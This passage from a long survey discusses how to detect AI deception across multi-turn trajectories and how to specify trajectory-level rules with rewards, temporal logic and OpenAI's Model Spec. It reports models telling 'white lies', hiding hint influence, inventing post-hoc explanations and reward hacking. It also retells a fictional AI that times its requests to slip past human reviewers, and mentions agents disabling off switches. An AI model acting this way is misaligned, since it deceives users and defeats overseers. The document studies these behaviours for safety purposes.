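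The user in this model gets all her evidence from the chatbot, whereas a real person might ask a doctor. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other's delusional statements fitted real chat logs better than one in which the chatbot doesn't influence the user. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that flattery caused the delusions.

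Chandra and colleagues point out that their chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of either side, so the belief she ends up with is a side effect. Single rounds are less clear-cut, because the chatbot chooses each message to raise her confidence in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Whether that counts as intentional deception depends on whether the definition applies to each message or to the final belief.

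### Contradictions, promises and concealment

Contradictions are easier to detect than selective evidence. If an agent says at turn 3 that it has sent a report and at turn 9 that it never sent it, at least one statement is false, and a monitor with the history can notice this. But the monitor can't tell from the contradiction alone which statement is false or whether the agent knew it was false. The agent may have believed it had sent the report until it found a delivery error at turn 8. *ASSERT* therefore looks for conversations in which a chatbot shifts into a misrepresentation, or keeps one up, without new evidence.

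A broken promise is even weaker evidence of intent. Suppose the office agent promises to delete its copy of the password after the job and then keeps it. The log proves that the agent broke its promise, but the agent may have forgotten, met an obstacle, or never meant to delete the password. Asking it afterwards may not help. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model says it has secretly chosen a number between 1 and 10 and later reveals a 7. If the model's earlier replies involve no randomness, its state just before the final answer is identical in every run. Random sampling can still make that answer 7 in one run and 4 in another, so the model can't have settled on a different number in each run beforehand. Similarly, an agent may compose its explanation of why it made a promise only when asked.

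Whether an agent concealed something depends on what it did earlier and on what the user needed to know. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, has reviewers judge the complete trajectory but requires them to identify a specific misleading event. An omission counts only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact mattered, and the response left the user with a false understanding. The office agent would meet this standard if it told its manager "the update has gone out, no problems" after noticing that it sent the password. The same statement wouldn't count if the agent had relied on a corrupted tool result that it had no reason to doubt.

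### Stated reasoning as evidence of intent

Despite these cases, a single output can sometimes reveal deception. If the office agent wrote to another agent, "Don't let the manager find out about the password", that message alone would be strong evidence of a plan to deceive. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends checking this reasoning for intent to misbehave.

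*Trilemma* (2026) contains a clear example of deception. A team was dividing up its work, and a colleague had privately said that she would fail at a platform review. Kimi K3 volunteered for the review and told the team that it wanted to build experience in that area. The message looks like an ordinary scheduling note, but in its reasoning the model had called this explanation "a white lie" that would protect her. The reasoning also mentions the private conversation, so a reviewer could recognise the deception from this step alone.

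Reasoning can also make a misleading act sound harmless. In another example from *Trilemma*, DeepSeek V4 Pro described its plan as "a slight misdirection but not a lie about anything sensitive". That may be a fair description of an effort to spare a colleague embarrassment, but an agent could describe a serious deception the same way, so a reviewer has to compare the description with what the agent did. A reviewer could also mistake a deceptive plan that the model considered and rejected for actual deception. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) do not count such cases as deception if the final answer is honest.

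*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied models that received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where an acknowledgment of the hint's influence appeared in a model's reasoning, none appeared in its answer. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, no mention of it appeared in either the reasoning or the answer. Reading a model's reasoning therefore can't rule out a hidden influence, though being influenced by a hint isn't the same as deceiving someone.

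Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of three models. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century and inserted the thought that the model hated humans and should therefore avoid Einstein. Across 50 such requests, the models named the expected item more than 99% of the time without the inserted text and between 7.8% and 26.4% of the time with it. When asked why the item was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason in only 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases, and often made up a respectable one. Because the inserted reasoning did affect the answers, a model's reasoning before an act is better evidence of the act's cause than its explanation afterwards.

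That evidence may become harder to obtain. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

A more radical objection is that there may be no deceptive thought to find. *Deep Deceptiveness* describes a fictional AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to stop any line of thought that leads towards deceiving them. The AI notices that long, unfamiliar requests cause delays, but it can't think about the reason, which is that people are reviewing them. It treats the delays as an abstract search problem and finds that it can avoid them by sending a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. Each step is a useful problem-solving method, but together they get the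 request past the reviewers.

The story illustrates why it is useful to have a definition that depends on how an AI would behave in other circumstances. A tester could ask whether the AI would still have waited for that weekday if the laboratory ran every request immediately. If not, the AI chose the timing for its effect on the reviewers, even though its reasoning never included any thought of deceiving them. The story is deliberately far-fetched and doesn't show that real models work this way.

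## What rewards and written rules can say about a whole task

Developers can tell an agent how to behave over a whole task by rewarding it during training or by writing rules for it. Most rewards in reinforcement learning are *Markov*, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. Unless the state records what the agent has read, such a reward can't penalize sending an email only when the agent has already read a secret file.

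### A reward for two actions

Suppose the office agent can read the installation notes, send an email, do both or do neither. Reading earns a reward of *a*, sending earns *b*, and doing nothing earns 0, whatever the agent did before. The developers don't mind either action alone, but they want doing both to score lower than doing just one.

If reading alone earns a and the email alone earns b, doing both earns a + b. This is less than a only if b is negative, and less than b only if a is negative. But if both are negative, doing nothing scores highest, and an agent that learns from this reward will do nothing. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it shrinks the second reward without changing its sign.

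One bit of memory removes the conflict. Let the bit be 0 until the agent reads the notes and 1 from then on, and subtract c from the reward for an email when the bit is 1. These are the totals with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4:

| What the agent does | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the notes | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the email | 2 | 2 |
| Sends the email, then reads the notes | 3 | 3 |
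| Reads the notes, then sends the email | 3 | −1 |

If c is larger than both a and b, the risky sequence earns less reward than either action alone. The memory also allows the reward to depend on the order of the actions, and only one order can leak the password. However, the reward still penalises the harmless email about finishing on Friday.

A developer who only wants the agent to send the email without reading the notes doesn't need the extra bit. With a = −1 and b = 2, sending the email alone earns 2, which is the highest total. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that each policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. But it also points out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must rank flawed policies correctly too. This reward doesn't, because reading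 the notes and then sending the email earns 1, while reading them and stopping earns −1. An agent that had already read the notes would therefore improve its score by sending the email.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The two-action problem is a small case of a general result. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three things a designer might mean by a task:

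- *A set of acceptable policies.* Every acceptable policy must earn the highest possible total, and every other policy must earn less.
- *An ordering of policies.* The designer might call some policies excellent, some tolerable and some terrible, and leave others unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.* This can cover how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task, which are a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. It proves that for each kind there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. The example of the office agent's two actions belongs to the third kind.

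In one of their examples, the acceptable policies for a robot on a grid are those that always move it in the same direction, whether left, right, up or down. The robot's state consists only of its coordinates. If always going right and always going up both earn the maximum reward, so does some policy that goes right in some squares and up in others. The reward for a move depends on the square and the direction, so it can't depend on whether the robot moves the same way elsewhere.

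Another example has the form of an "exclusive or": the agent passes through two states and must choose a different action in each. Many companies have a rule like this for payments. Suppose an agent can use account A or account B to prepare a payment, and either account to approve it, but the same account must not do both. Let p be the reward for preparing the payment and q the reward for approving it, with a subscript for the account. The acceptable policies are AB and BA, and their totals add up to

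(p_A + q_B) + (p_B + q_A) = (p_A + q_A) + (p_B + q_B).

The right-hand side is the sum for the forbidden policies, AA and BB. If AB and BA both earn the maximum, V, then AA and BB together earn 2V. Neither can earn more than V, so both earn V, and the reward gives the agent no reason to follow the rule. If the state recorded which account had prepared the payment, the developers could reward approval by the other account.

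Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, in which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as they all earn more than every unacceptable policy. The payment rule fails this test too, because the two sums are equal. But the weaker standard does help with a rule that account A must be used in at least one step, because a reward of 1 for each use of A gives AA a total of 2, AB and BA a total of 1 each, and BB nothing.

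A designer can use an algorithm by Abel and colleagues to check whether a suitable reward exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each policy in the set visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then searches for rewards that give the acceptable policies the same total and the other policies lower totals, with the largest possible margin between them. If the margin is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. If the margin is zero, as it is for the payment rule, no Markov reward can express the task.

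The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. However, it needs a finite environment that the designer knows completely, and an office doesn't meet those conditions. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

To see how common the problem is, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Developers wouldn't normally ask for a random set of policies, so these results don't show how often the problem affects real tasks, but the payment rule shows that it can affect a sensible one.

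### Limits, risks and possibilities

Skalse and Abate study three families of tasks that developers are more likely to want, one of which involves several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking the policies by a fixed weighted sum of those rewards.

Fixed weights can't express a spending limit. Suppose each report costs $5 to produce, and an agent should finish as many as possible while spending no more than $100 per run on average. If the reward for a report outweighs the penalty for spending $5, the agent will keep producing reports past the limit, and if the penalty is larger, it won't produce any. Except in trivial cases, the same theorem also rules out strict priorities, where no gain in a lower objective can make up for any loss in a higher one. Nayebi's weighted sum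 of five utilities behaves like a strict ranking only because each utility has a limit.

Another family involves caution about risk. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone prefers a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often model this by applying a curved function, such as the square root, to the total reward. Each additional unit of reward then matters less to an agent that already has a lot. Going from 0 to 1 raises the square root by 1, while going from 100 to 101 raises it by about 0.05. A Markov reward must give the same amount in both cases unless the state reveals the running total. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount rate is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can match such a curved function of another reward's total across all conceivable trajectories.

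The last family matters most for power and deference. Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. The agent doesn't have to return, but it must not do anything that would make returning impossible.

If a designer knows the building, she can write a Markov reward for this by penalising every room with no way out. But suppose a storeroom door locks behind the agent in one building and not in another. The reward should penalise entering the storeroom only in the first building, but a Markov reward depends only on the room and the action, so it must be the same in both. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express a truly modal task in every environment.

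Adding history doesn't solve this problem, since an agent that has never tried the door can't learn from its own record whether the door locks. An instruction to keep the stop button working is also modal. A log would record the office agent's server move, but not that the button could no longer stop the job. Skalse and Abate regard methods for avoiding side effects as attempts to solve modal tasks, and note that specialised training methods already exist for some tasks in each of the three families.

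### What memory costs

Where the problem is missing history, the obvious reply is to add the history to the state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a simple recipe. If u(h) is how good a history h is, the reward for the next step t is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Suppose the reward for each step is the value of the history after that step minus the value of the history before it. When we add up these rewards over a task, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the value of the whole history minus the value of an empty one. Any score for a whole trajectory can therefore be turned into a reward for each step.

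However, computing this reward may require a complete memory of past steps. If ten different things can happen at each step, there are ten billion possible histories of ten steps. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so fast. An agent that treated each history as a new situation would need examples of nearly all of them.

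Most rules need much less memory. A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and co-authors proposed in 2018, keeps only the part of the history that affects the reward. It has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives a reward that depends on the move. The office agent's machine needs the same two states as Schneider's monitor, but it penalizes the agent for sending the email instead of halting the agent.

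When an agent learns, each combination of an environment state and a machine state counts as a separate state. Remembering one yes-or-no fact therefore doubles the number of states, and remembering ten independent ones multiplies it by 1,024. Tracking a $100 budget in whole dollars multiplies it by about a hundred. An agent that recognises what these states have in common can learn from far fewer examples than if it learned each one separately. A language model already has much of its history in its context, so the developers' main difficulty may be computing a reward that takes the history into account.

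### Preferences that memory cannot rescue

Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward can express preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Their result allows the discount to vary from step to step. The examples in the table apply the axioms to cases discussed earlier.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it | Does memory help? |
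|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are comparable, even if they are equally good | Refusing to rank runs of different lengths | No |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not go round in circles | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A | No |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides does not change the ranking | A limit on average spending | No |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | A ban that no benefit can outweigh | No |
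| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can shrink the differences between what may follow, but not reverse them | Objecting to an email only after the agent has read the notes | Yes |

The two-action example violates the axiom of temporal γ-indifference. Sending the email is better than waiting before the agent reads the notes, but worse afterwards. A discount between 0 and 1 can't reverse a preference in this way. If the state includes what the agent has read, sending the email before reading and sending it after are different events, and the conflict disappears. Bowling and colleagues trace the exclusive-or example to the same axiom.

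The other four axioms are necessary even for a reward that depends on the full history. Thornley's proposal for shutdownable agents deliberately violates one of them, completeness, because the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. No reward can represent this lack of preference, although Cullen and colleagues' reward can train an agent to choose run lengths at random.

A limit on average spending violates independence. Suppose the limit is $100. One plan finishes 10 reports for $100, and another finishes 20 for $150, so the developers choose the first. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that someone cancels the job before it starts, at no cost. On average, the first plan then finishes 5 reports for $50, and the second finishes 10 for $75. Both are within the limit, so the developers now prefer the second plan. Tracking what the agent has spent in the current run doesn't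 help, because the limit applies to the average over many runs. If the limit applied to each run instead, a reward that used a running total could penalise the dollar that exceeds the limit.

An absolute ban violates continuity, the assumption that a small enough risk of a bad outcome can be worth taking for a better one. If an agent loses 1,000 points for leaking a password and earns 1 for each finished report, a plan that is sure to leak one password can make up for it by finishing 1,001 extra reports. A larger penalty increases the number of reports needed but doesn't create a ban. If no agent could ever finish more than 500 reports, a penalty of 1,000 would be enough to rule out any plan that is sure to cause a leak, but a small chance of one might still be worth taking.

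Rewards can't express some secrecy rules, for the same arithmetical reason that they can't express the payment rule. The scheduling assistant described earlier offers Monday if the user has an ordinary meeting on Wednesday, and Tuesday if she has a job interview instead. She would accept an assistant that always offers Monday or one that always offers Tuesday, but not one whose choice reveals the interview. An assistant that swaps the two days would reveal it too. Whatever the rewards, the expected totals of the two acceptable policies add up to the same amount as those of the two revealing ones. So if both acceptable policies earn the maximum, both revealing ones do too.

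Memory fixed the payment rule because one run included both steps, but it can't fix this one because the meeting and the interview belong to different runs. The developers could reward only Monday offers, which would protect the secret but impose an arbitrary restriction, or they could calculate a reward from many runs at once.

### Rules in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about what happens over time. Abel and colleagues point to several proposals for using one version, linear temporal logic, to give tasks to agents that learn from rewards. Linear temporal logic adds symbols to ordinary logic, including G for "at every step from now on" and F for "at this step or some later one". From ordinary logic, it keeps the arrow for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not".

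The rule against sending emails after reading the notes becomes

G(read → G ¬email).

The formula means that if the agent reads the notes at any step, it sends no email from then on. This is a safety property, and the office agent breaks it at step 4.

A rule about keeping promises might be

G(promise → F report).

A written rule can require that whenever the agent promises a report, it delivers one at that step or later. This is a liveness property, but when a task has a definite end, we can read "eventually" (F in temporal logic) as "before the end" and check the rule against the complete record.

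With a formula like this, developers don't have to search for suitable reward values, but the formula only separates trajectories that comply from those that don't. An agent breaks the rule whether it sends one forbidden email or fifty, and training may need a score that distinguishes the two cases. Formulas and rewards work well together. A computer can translate many such formulas into a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, and developers can attach rewards to the machine's transitions or use it to check an agent while it runs.

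Applying the formula also requires the kind of judgement Ray describes, because someone still has to decide whether a message counts as a promise or reveals a password.

As Skalse and Abate note, linear temporal logic describes only what in fact occurs, so it can't express modal rules. Computation tree logic can, because it considers all the ways in which events might continue. The formula

AG EF stopped

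means that from every state the agent might reach, at least one continuation leads to a state where it has stopped. This looks like a rule for keeping an agent under control, but it is too weak. An agent that had destroyed its off switch would still satisfy it if the agent *could* choose to stop by itself. A better rule would have to specify what people can bring about without the agent's cooperation.

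### OpenAI's rules for scope and resources

Developers also write rules for their models in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule within a conversation, but users can override lower-level ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added the main rules for agents in September 2025. The wording discussed here dates from October 2025, and OpenAI updated it in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to cover teenage users, false premises and models' capabilities.

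The table groups the most relevant rules by what they govern. A *disposition* is how an agent would act across many situations, including some that may never arise, so it is a property of the policy.

| Subject | Rule in brief | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Stay within the agreed scope, and stop when its timer runs out | Trajectory |
| Side effects | Keep them small, proportionate and reversible where possible | Trajectory, and what people could still undo |
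| Resources | Do not acquire them without authorisation | Output or trajectory |
| Goals | Do not pursue resources or self-preservation for their own sake | Disposition |
| Honesty | Do not state falsehoods, withhold important facts or pursue hidden goals | Output, trajectory and disposition |
| Oversight | After breaking the rules, stop and tell a person | Trajectory |
| Testing | Treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation | Disposition |

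The rule on authority is the closest to a formal specification. Agent and user must agree which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must ask. OpenAI suggests recording this in a structured form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any further details. A reviewer can check the permitted tools one action at a time, but needs a running total to check the cost.

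In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent has a $4,000 budget and 24 hours to book a business trip to London. "Total spending never exceeds $4,000" is easy to write in temporal logic. But it takes judgement to decide whether a cheaper hotel across the river is close enough when the user wants to stay near Canary Wharf, or whether a business-class ticket is reasonable when it fits the budget. If the agent's scope is too narrow, it will keep asking for approval, and OpenAI warns that users may get into the habit of approving everything.

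Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When it expires, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope, and any action after the time limit proves a violation. The wording covers the agent's own actions and requires its sub-agents to follow the same scope, including any request to stop. It is less clear whether the wording covers an ordinary program that the agent started earlier and that is still running on a rented server.

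Under the rule on side effects, an agent should make each action proportionate to its objective. This can catch a single large mistake, such as deleting a folder to free some space. But the club treasurer could follow the rule every time she took over another key or login, because each step helped with the job at hand. OpenAI lists expanding permissions among the side effects an agent should minimise, so a reviewer could object to the total access gained. However, the document doesn't specify a baseline for measuring that total, and the baseline largely determined how well the penalties on attainable utility limited slow accumulation.

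OpenAI treats acquiring resources as a high-risk activity that always requires authorisation. A reviewer who knows the agent's instructions can often tell from the log whether the agent had authorisation. A separate rule bars the agent from adopting goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power, data and credentials. This rule concerns motives, which can differ between two agents that rent the same servers with permission.

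The ban on such goals exempts considerations that are "strictly instrumental" to following instructions. The exemption is necessary because an agent can't do much without some computing power and access. But the theorems about power-seeking concern this same case, in which an agent seeks resources as a means to some other goal. An agent that gathers too much access in order to finish its assigned task more reliably might not break the ban, so the rules on scope and side effects would have to stop it.

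### OpenAI's rules for honesty and oversight

OpenAI's honesty rule forbids making intentionally false statements and deliberately withholding facts that would materially change a user's understanding. The second part would apply to the agent that reported only the five favourable test results, if it left out the others deliberately. The rule also forbids covertly pursuing goals, which may leave no trace in any one conversation.

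A user or developer can override OpenAI's honesty rule with an explicit instruction, such as telling a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it uses. A reviewer who saw only the chatbot's reply might call it deceptive, not knowing that the developer's instruction made it acceptable under the rules. OpenAI notes, however, that misleading people in this way may violate its usage policies.

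One of the examples about confidentiality has the same structure as noninterference. The model's confidential instructions forbid it to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether they contain that word. OpenAI accepts a refusal because the model would also have refused if the word hadn't been there, so the refusal reveals nothing. The user then asks whether the model recognises the phrase "Never use the word". This time a refusal breaks the rule, because the model would have answered normally if the guess had been wrong. Whether the same reply, "Sorry, I can't help with that", is acceptable depends on what the model would have done under other instructions.

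The rule on oversight requires an agent that has acted outside its instructions to stop immediately and tell a person. In temporal logic, with X for "at the next step", this is roughly

G(violation → X(stop and report)).

A reviewer can check from the log whether the agent followed this duty, but the agent can follow it only if it recognises the violation. The duty also appears in the section on honesty, which users can override. On a literal reading, it therefore has less protection than the rules on scope and side effects, which are at root level.

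OpenAI also wants models to act as though side effects are real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when they are probably being tested. Its stated reason is consistency between training, evaluation and deployment. No single test can show that a model follows this rule.

### What prose leaves to judgement

OpenAI accepts in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters. "Be honest", for example, is a good value but doesn't settle every case. For side effects, it lists considerations that the model must weigh against finishing the job quickly and well. As systems become more autonomous, OpenAI expects them to depend more on broader skills, such as avoiding bad surprises and keeping track of what a user intends over time.

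Judgement has an advantage over a formal rule here because a competent reader can tell the Friday email from the one about tulip-44 without a separate rule for every way of disguising a password. But two competent readers may disagree, especially about words like "proportionate" that nobody can measure.

OpenAI tries to reduce such disagreement with examples, and its standard for a good rule is that one reader can use it to answer a realistic prompt and another can tell whether the answer complies. That standard suits a single reply. Most of the document's examples are short exchanges that illustrate one decision, although some also describe an agent's actions. An exchange in which the agent offers to archive old emails instead of deleting them explains reversibility well, but it gives much less guidance about an agent that makes two hundred small, reversible changes over a week, when the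 user would object only to the combined result.

A clear rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the document, partly because training can't cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right outputs in training for reasons its developers didn't intend, and then behave differently when the situation changes.

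## Training experiments on steps, conversations and episodes

A written rule changes a model's behaviour in training only if breaking it lowers the model's score, and the score can depend only on what the scorer is given. Suppose a reward model is given the office agent's email to the supplier but not the installation notes. It has to give the line "our reference is tulip-44" the same score whether tulip-44 is an order number or the server's password, so training on its scores can't teach the agent to distinguish the two.

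### What a reward model sees

To build a reward model, developers usually collect choices between two responses to the same prompt. They then fit a function r so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The language model then learns to write high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

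Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe scoring behaviour as compression, because many different behaviours receive the same score. A flawed evaluator can give an invented argument as high a score as a valid proof. *Reward hacking* happens when training exploits such scoring errors, raising the score while making the behaviour worse by the developers' real standards.

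Automatic checks have gaps too. If a program checks only whether a job finished, an agent that returned its spare servers scores the same as one that kept them. Adding the rental log would show the difference, but the agent that kept the servers would score lower only if the developers or raters counted that as a fault.

### From clips of behaviour to single replies

Early work on learning from human choices showed raters more than one action at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and co-authors had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, then fitted a reward for each state and action so that the chosen clips had higher total rewards. Later work on chatbots, such as InstructGPT, had raters compare single replies.

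Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that the rater judges only what the clip shows. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that raters also judge what they imagine will happen next. In their example, a robot has to reach some treasure and gets a reward of −1 for each step. Clip A shows one step to the left and clip B shows two steps to the right, so their totals are −1 and −2. But a rater will choose B if they think the left side is a dead end, and A if they think the robot can leave at the left edge and reappear on the right, near the treasure.

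Marklund and Van Roy therefore add a term to the score of a clip with T steps:

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + ... + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

V(s_T) is the rater's estimate of all the reward that will follow the clip's last state. The estimate can be wrong.

Leaving out this term, V, could teach an agent to gather resources for their own sake. Suppose a clip shows the office agent renting ten servers, at a cost of 1. One rater expects the servers to save a deadline, adds 5 and scores the clip at 4. Another expects them to sit idle, subtracts 3 and scores it at −4. Both raters want the same thing, but only the first prefers this clip to one in which the agent does nothing. If the developers fit a reward without V, the benefit the first rater expected becomes part of the reward for renting servers, and the agent may learn to rent them when there is no deadline.

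Marklund and Van Roy make a similar point about chess. A rater may often choose clips in which a player captures the queen, but only because the capture helps the player win. They cite evidence from Christiano's experiments that the fitted rewards included rewards the raters expected to come later.

Another method scores each action by comparing it with the best one available. This takes the future into account, but it assumes that the rater understands the environment. If the rater wrongly believes that the robot can move off the left edge and reappear on the right, an agent with an accurate model of the environment will infer that the left edge itself is valuable.

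Marklund and Van Roy prove that separating r from V avoids this mistake under two assumptions. The first is that r and V together reproduce the rater's choices between clips, and the second is that the rater expects each clip to have only a passing effect on the long-run future. Under these assumptions, r alone ranks complete futures as the rater would, even when the rater's beliefs are wrong. The second assumption is a serious restriction for safety, because an agent that breaks its off switch may change the future permanently, and the theorem does not cover a rater who realises this.

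### Scoring a whole conversation

Raters have less to imagine when they see the complete conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that can either answer a question or ask for more details. A rater can't easily tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply.

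The experiment tested this with a simulated teacher and student. At the start, the teacher doesn't know how the student prefers to learn, such as through discussion rather than lectures. Two smaller models played these roles. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the conversations used to prepare them and judged which of two conversations was better.

The baseline was a teacher whose reward model compared two replies at a single turn. The judge was told to consider each reply's effect on the overall conversation but didn't see how the conversation continued. The table shows how often two teachers trained on complete conversations beat this baseline in 1,000 test conversations.

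| Training on complete conversations | Model with 770 million parameters | Model with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| Directly on preferences | 72.3% | At least 93% |

The teacher in the bottom row learned to produce conversations that the judge preferred to those of its own current version. This method doesn't need to put the preferences on a single scale, so it can handle cyclic preferences, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

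Shani and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the judge saw a complete continuation after each of the two replies. A smaller judge preferred the teacher with a reward model for whole conversations to this baseline 59% of the time and to the ordinary single-turn baseline 60% of the time, so seeing one reply's consequences helped very little. They suggest that estimates of these consequences become outdated as training changes what the teacher would do next.

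These results show that a model learns to please a judge better when it is trained on that judge's verdicts on whole conversations. They are weaker evidence about human pupils, because AI models played the student and chose the winners.

In another experiment, the model played a car dealer and its reward was the sale price. Training on preferences between whole conversations gave an average price score of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for training with a reward model fitted to the same kind of data. Shani and colleagues note that asking too high a price may look bad at the time but work well as part of a longer strategy. The freedom to make such moves also makes the method riskier, because a dealer who raised the price by misleading the customer would score as well as one who raised it by bargaining honestly.

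### Deciding which step deserves the credit

A rating of a whole conversation doesn't show which turns led to it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. Shani and colleagues handle it by training a second model to predict, at each turn, how the judge will rate the conversation once it ends.

If the predicted chance of a favourable verdict rises from 60% to 75% after the teacher suggests a discussion, the suggestion earns a credit of 0.15. If a later remark lowers the prediction to 65%, it loses 0.10. Over the conversation, these changes add up to the difference between the final verdict and the first prediction, much as in Bowling and colleagues' method for turning a score for a history into rewards for steps. But the predictions are learned, and a poor one assigns credit to the wrong turn.

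The discount rate also affects credit assignment. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training multi-turn agents, describes a "length tax". Adding a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn, which reduces the value of those rewards by 5% at γ = 0.95. Discounting shortened trajectories on both easy and hard tasks.

This matters for deference because asking permission may be such a turn. If the office agent asks its manager five questions and the answer is always yes, its later rewards shrink to 0.95⁵, or 77%, of their original value. Unless the questions improve the result or earn a reward of their own, the agent learns to stop asking. Setting γ to 1 removes this discount, but according to Turner and colleagues' theorems, agents have the most reason to preserve their options when γ is close to 1.

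### Judging advice after its consequences

A rater who has read a whole conversation may still have to guess what happens next. For example, a shopper can leave a chat happy and then discover at home that the television lacks the feature she asked for. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots with feedback from before and after such a discovery.

In the main experiment, the chatbot had information about the features of three products that a simulated customer lacked. The customer asked questions, chose one product or none, and rated the service. With immediate feedback, the customer gave the rating before learning whether the choice met its requirement. With hindsight feedback, the customer gave the rating after a simulation showed the outcome. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and ran the simulation, and smaller Llama models were trained on 10,000 of its preferences for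 each task.

Liang and colleagues compared the ratings with a separate measure of how well the customer had done:

- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that failed her requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price she paid.

Buying a $1,000 television when an $800 one had the required feature therefore scored 0.8. If no television had the feature, the best result was to buy nothing.

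As a Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's actual results got worse and eventually became negative. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and results. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback told her the truth. Liang and colleagues also found that hindsight training led to better results and higher satisfaction in a study with real users.

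Hindsight works here because the outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot described the product. A false claim about resolution can raise the customer's expectations, but it doesn't change the screen's resolution. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot has no incentive to cause them if its claims aren't an input to the simulation.

The method can only penalise harm that appears in the outcome. If a chatbot kept a customer's address without permission and this had no consequences during the simulated period, the customer would have no reason to lower her rating. Belief misalignment, which measures how far a dialogue moves a listener from the truth, could also be used to score a whole conversation and doesn't require an outcome.

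### Optimising one step at a time

Another weakness of rewarding later results is that an agent can use early steps to influence how someone judges later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. At least two steps must be necessary for the high reward, and none can be enough alone. Their remedy provides the strongest argument so far for training agents on individual steps.

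Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + ...

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's forecast:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

A(sᵢ, aᵢ) is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

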